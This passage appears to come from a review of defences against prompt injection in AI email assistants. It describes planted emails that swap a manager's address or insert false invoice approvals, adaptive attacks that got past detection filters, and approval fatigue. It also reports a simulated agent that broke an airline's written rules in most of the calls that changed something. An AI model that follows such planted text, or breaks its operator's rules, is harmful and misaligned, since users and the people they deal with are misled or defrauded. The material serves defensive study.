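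If the stranger's email orders the assistant to forward the summary, the second step will probably catch it. But if the email merely states that the manager has a new address, nothing in it would prompt a model that reads only that email to call a tool. The new address also has the right format, so it can pass the first step. Yu, Cheng and Liu acknowledge this weakness with a similar example, in which a false address for a doctor diverts a payment. They say AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, so its near-zero rates don't show how often substituting a false address would work.

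The method is easier to add than CaMeL because the agent keeps its usual way of working. But it relies on a model to clean hostile text correctly, and the researchers didn't test it with text written to defeat the cleaner.

### Results when the attacker adapts

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that adapts to ten defences without being told which one it faces. A language model takes earlier attack texts and their success rates, proposes reasons why some failed, and writes a new one. PIGuard, a filter trained to detect planted instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

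Five defences, including PIGuard, had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks close to zero with that model, but the adaptive attacker got past all of them except Progent. This result supports enforcing rules outside the model, although some of the emails that Wu and colleagues wrote for mail agents got past Progent.

The user's wording also greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user had specified. In the mail example, a request that gives the manager's address specifies both the action and the recipient. "Send it to my manager" specifies the action but leaves the address open. "Deal with today's mail" leaves both open, so the assistant takes even the action from the emails, and attacks succeeded far more often against such requests. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by having the user choose the manager's address from a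 list once, before the assistant reads anything.

Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL and several other defences against adaptive attacks in three other environments, which cover personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. No defence combined strong security with a high rate of completed tasks in all three. A defence could fail this standard by blocking most of the agent's work along with the attacks, so the result doesn't mean that attackers defeated every defence.

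### What a person has to see before approving

A developer can also require the user's approval before the assistant sends anything. This approval is of little use unless the user sees the call that will actually run. If the model writes the approval request, the user may see "Send the summary to your manager?" when the call contains the stranger's address.

Ordinary software should therefore build the approval screen from the call itself. It should show:

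- the full recipient address, since a display name can say anything
- the complete text and any attachments
- where the address came from, such as "found in an email received today, not in your contacts"
- the user's original request

The software then has to send exactly what the user approved. If the model changes the address or text afterwards, it needs a new approval. In NOMOS, each approval covers a single attempt, so the agent has to ask again even to retry a failed call. The software also looks for approval only in the user's messages, because a planted email could lead the model to claim the user had already agreed.

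How much one approval covers matters even without an attacker. In a simulated airline service desk, an undefended agent built on gemma-4-26B broke the airline's written rules in 66.3% of the calls that changed something. The figure was 36.8% if one confirmation could cover a batch of changes, so many of the violations in the first count were changes the customer had approved only as part of a group.

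Approval becomes a weaker safeguard as requests become routine. Suppose a user confirms 40 emails a day and an attack arrives once a month. The user will approve about 1,200 legitimate emails for every malicious one, and each uneventful approval gives them less reason to read the next request. If they check only one request in five, four out of five attacks will get through. The developer may not notice the decline, because the confirmation screen still works as designed.

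Asking the user for approval less often should help. A fixed rule could let the assistant send summaries to the manager's known address without asking, and require approval only when the address is new or came from an email. The stranger's request would then trigger a prompt the user rarely sees, with a visible reason to refuse. The rule can't cover every case, and the assistant still has to wait for approval if the user is away.

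None of the papers on these defences measures how often real users notice a swapped address, so human approval has no attack success or task completion rate to compare with AgentDojo's. A developer could measure this detection rate with harmless test requests, provided users know such tests take place.

### The right address and the wrong summary

Suppose the assistant sends one email to the manager's correct address, as the user asked. But the stranger's message has led the model to write that the finance department has approved an invoice, or to leave out a colleague's complaint. The call breaks no rule, but the manager may pay the invoice.

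ScopeGate doesn't restrict what the summary says. An and colleagues exclude attacks that only change text from IPIGuard's scope, arguing that they pose little practical risk because they usually cause no direct action. That underestimates the risk here, because the manager can act on a false summary. CaMeL's records would show that outsiders influenced the summary, but they would show the same for any accurate summary of outsiders' emails. The parsing method may leave in a false sentence about an invoice, since the sentence needn't trigger a tool call. The user could catch it by reading the original emails, but they wanted the assistant to save them that work.

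It isn't obvious which attempts to influence an agent count as attacks. Wang and colleagues propose that a sender is attacking when they try to decide something they have no authority to decide. A job applicant may describe their own skills, but may not tell the agent to hire them or claim that the personnel department has approved the hire. By the same test, a supplier may state the amount of its invoice, but may not claim that the customer's finance department has approved it. To apply this test, software would have to determine who has authority over each claim in an email, and the sender's address alone rarely shows that. A supplier can also lie about something within its authority, which Wang and colleagues count as ordinary data manipulation.

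Software can check a few claims against a reliable record. The guard by Wu and colleagues did this with reported mailbox faults, and an invoice system could confirm whether finance has approved a payment, but most statements in a day's mail have no such record.

A developer can at least limit how much one email affects the rest of the summary. The assistant could summarise each email in a separate model call, and ordinary software could put the sender's address above each entry. The stranger's email then can't hide the colleague's complaint, and the claim about the invoice appears under the stranger's address. This takes more model calls, and the summary loses connections between related emails. The manager still has to decide whether to believe the stranger's entry, and may trust it more because it came from an employee.
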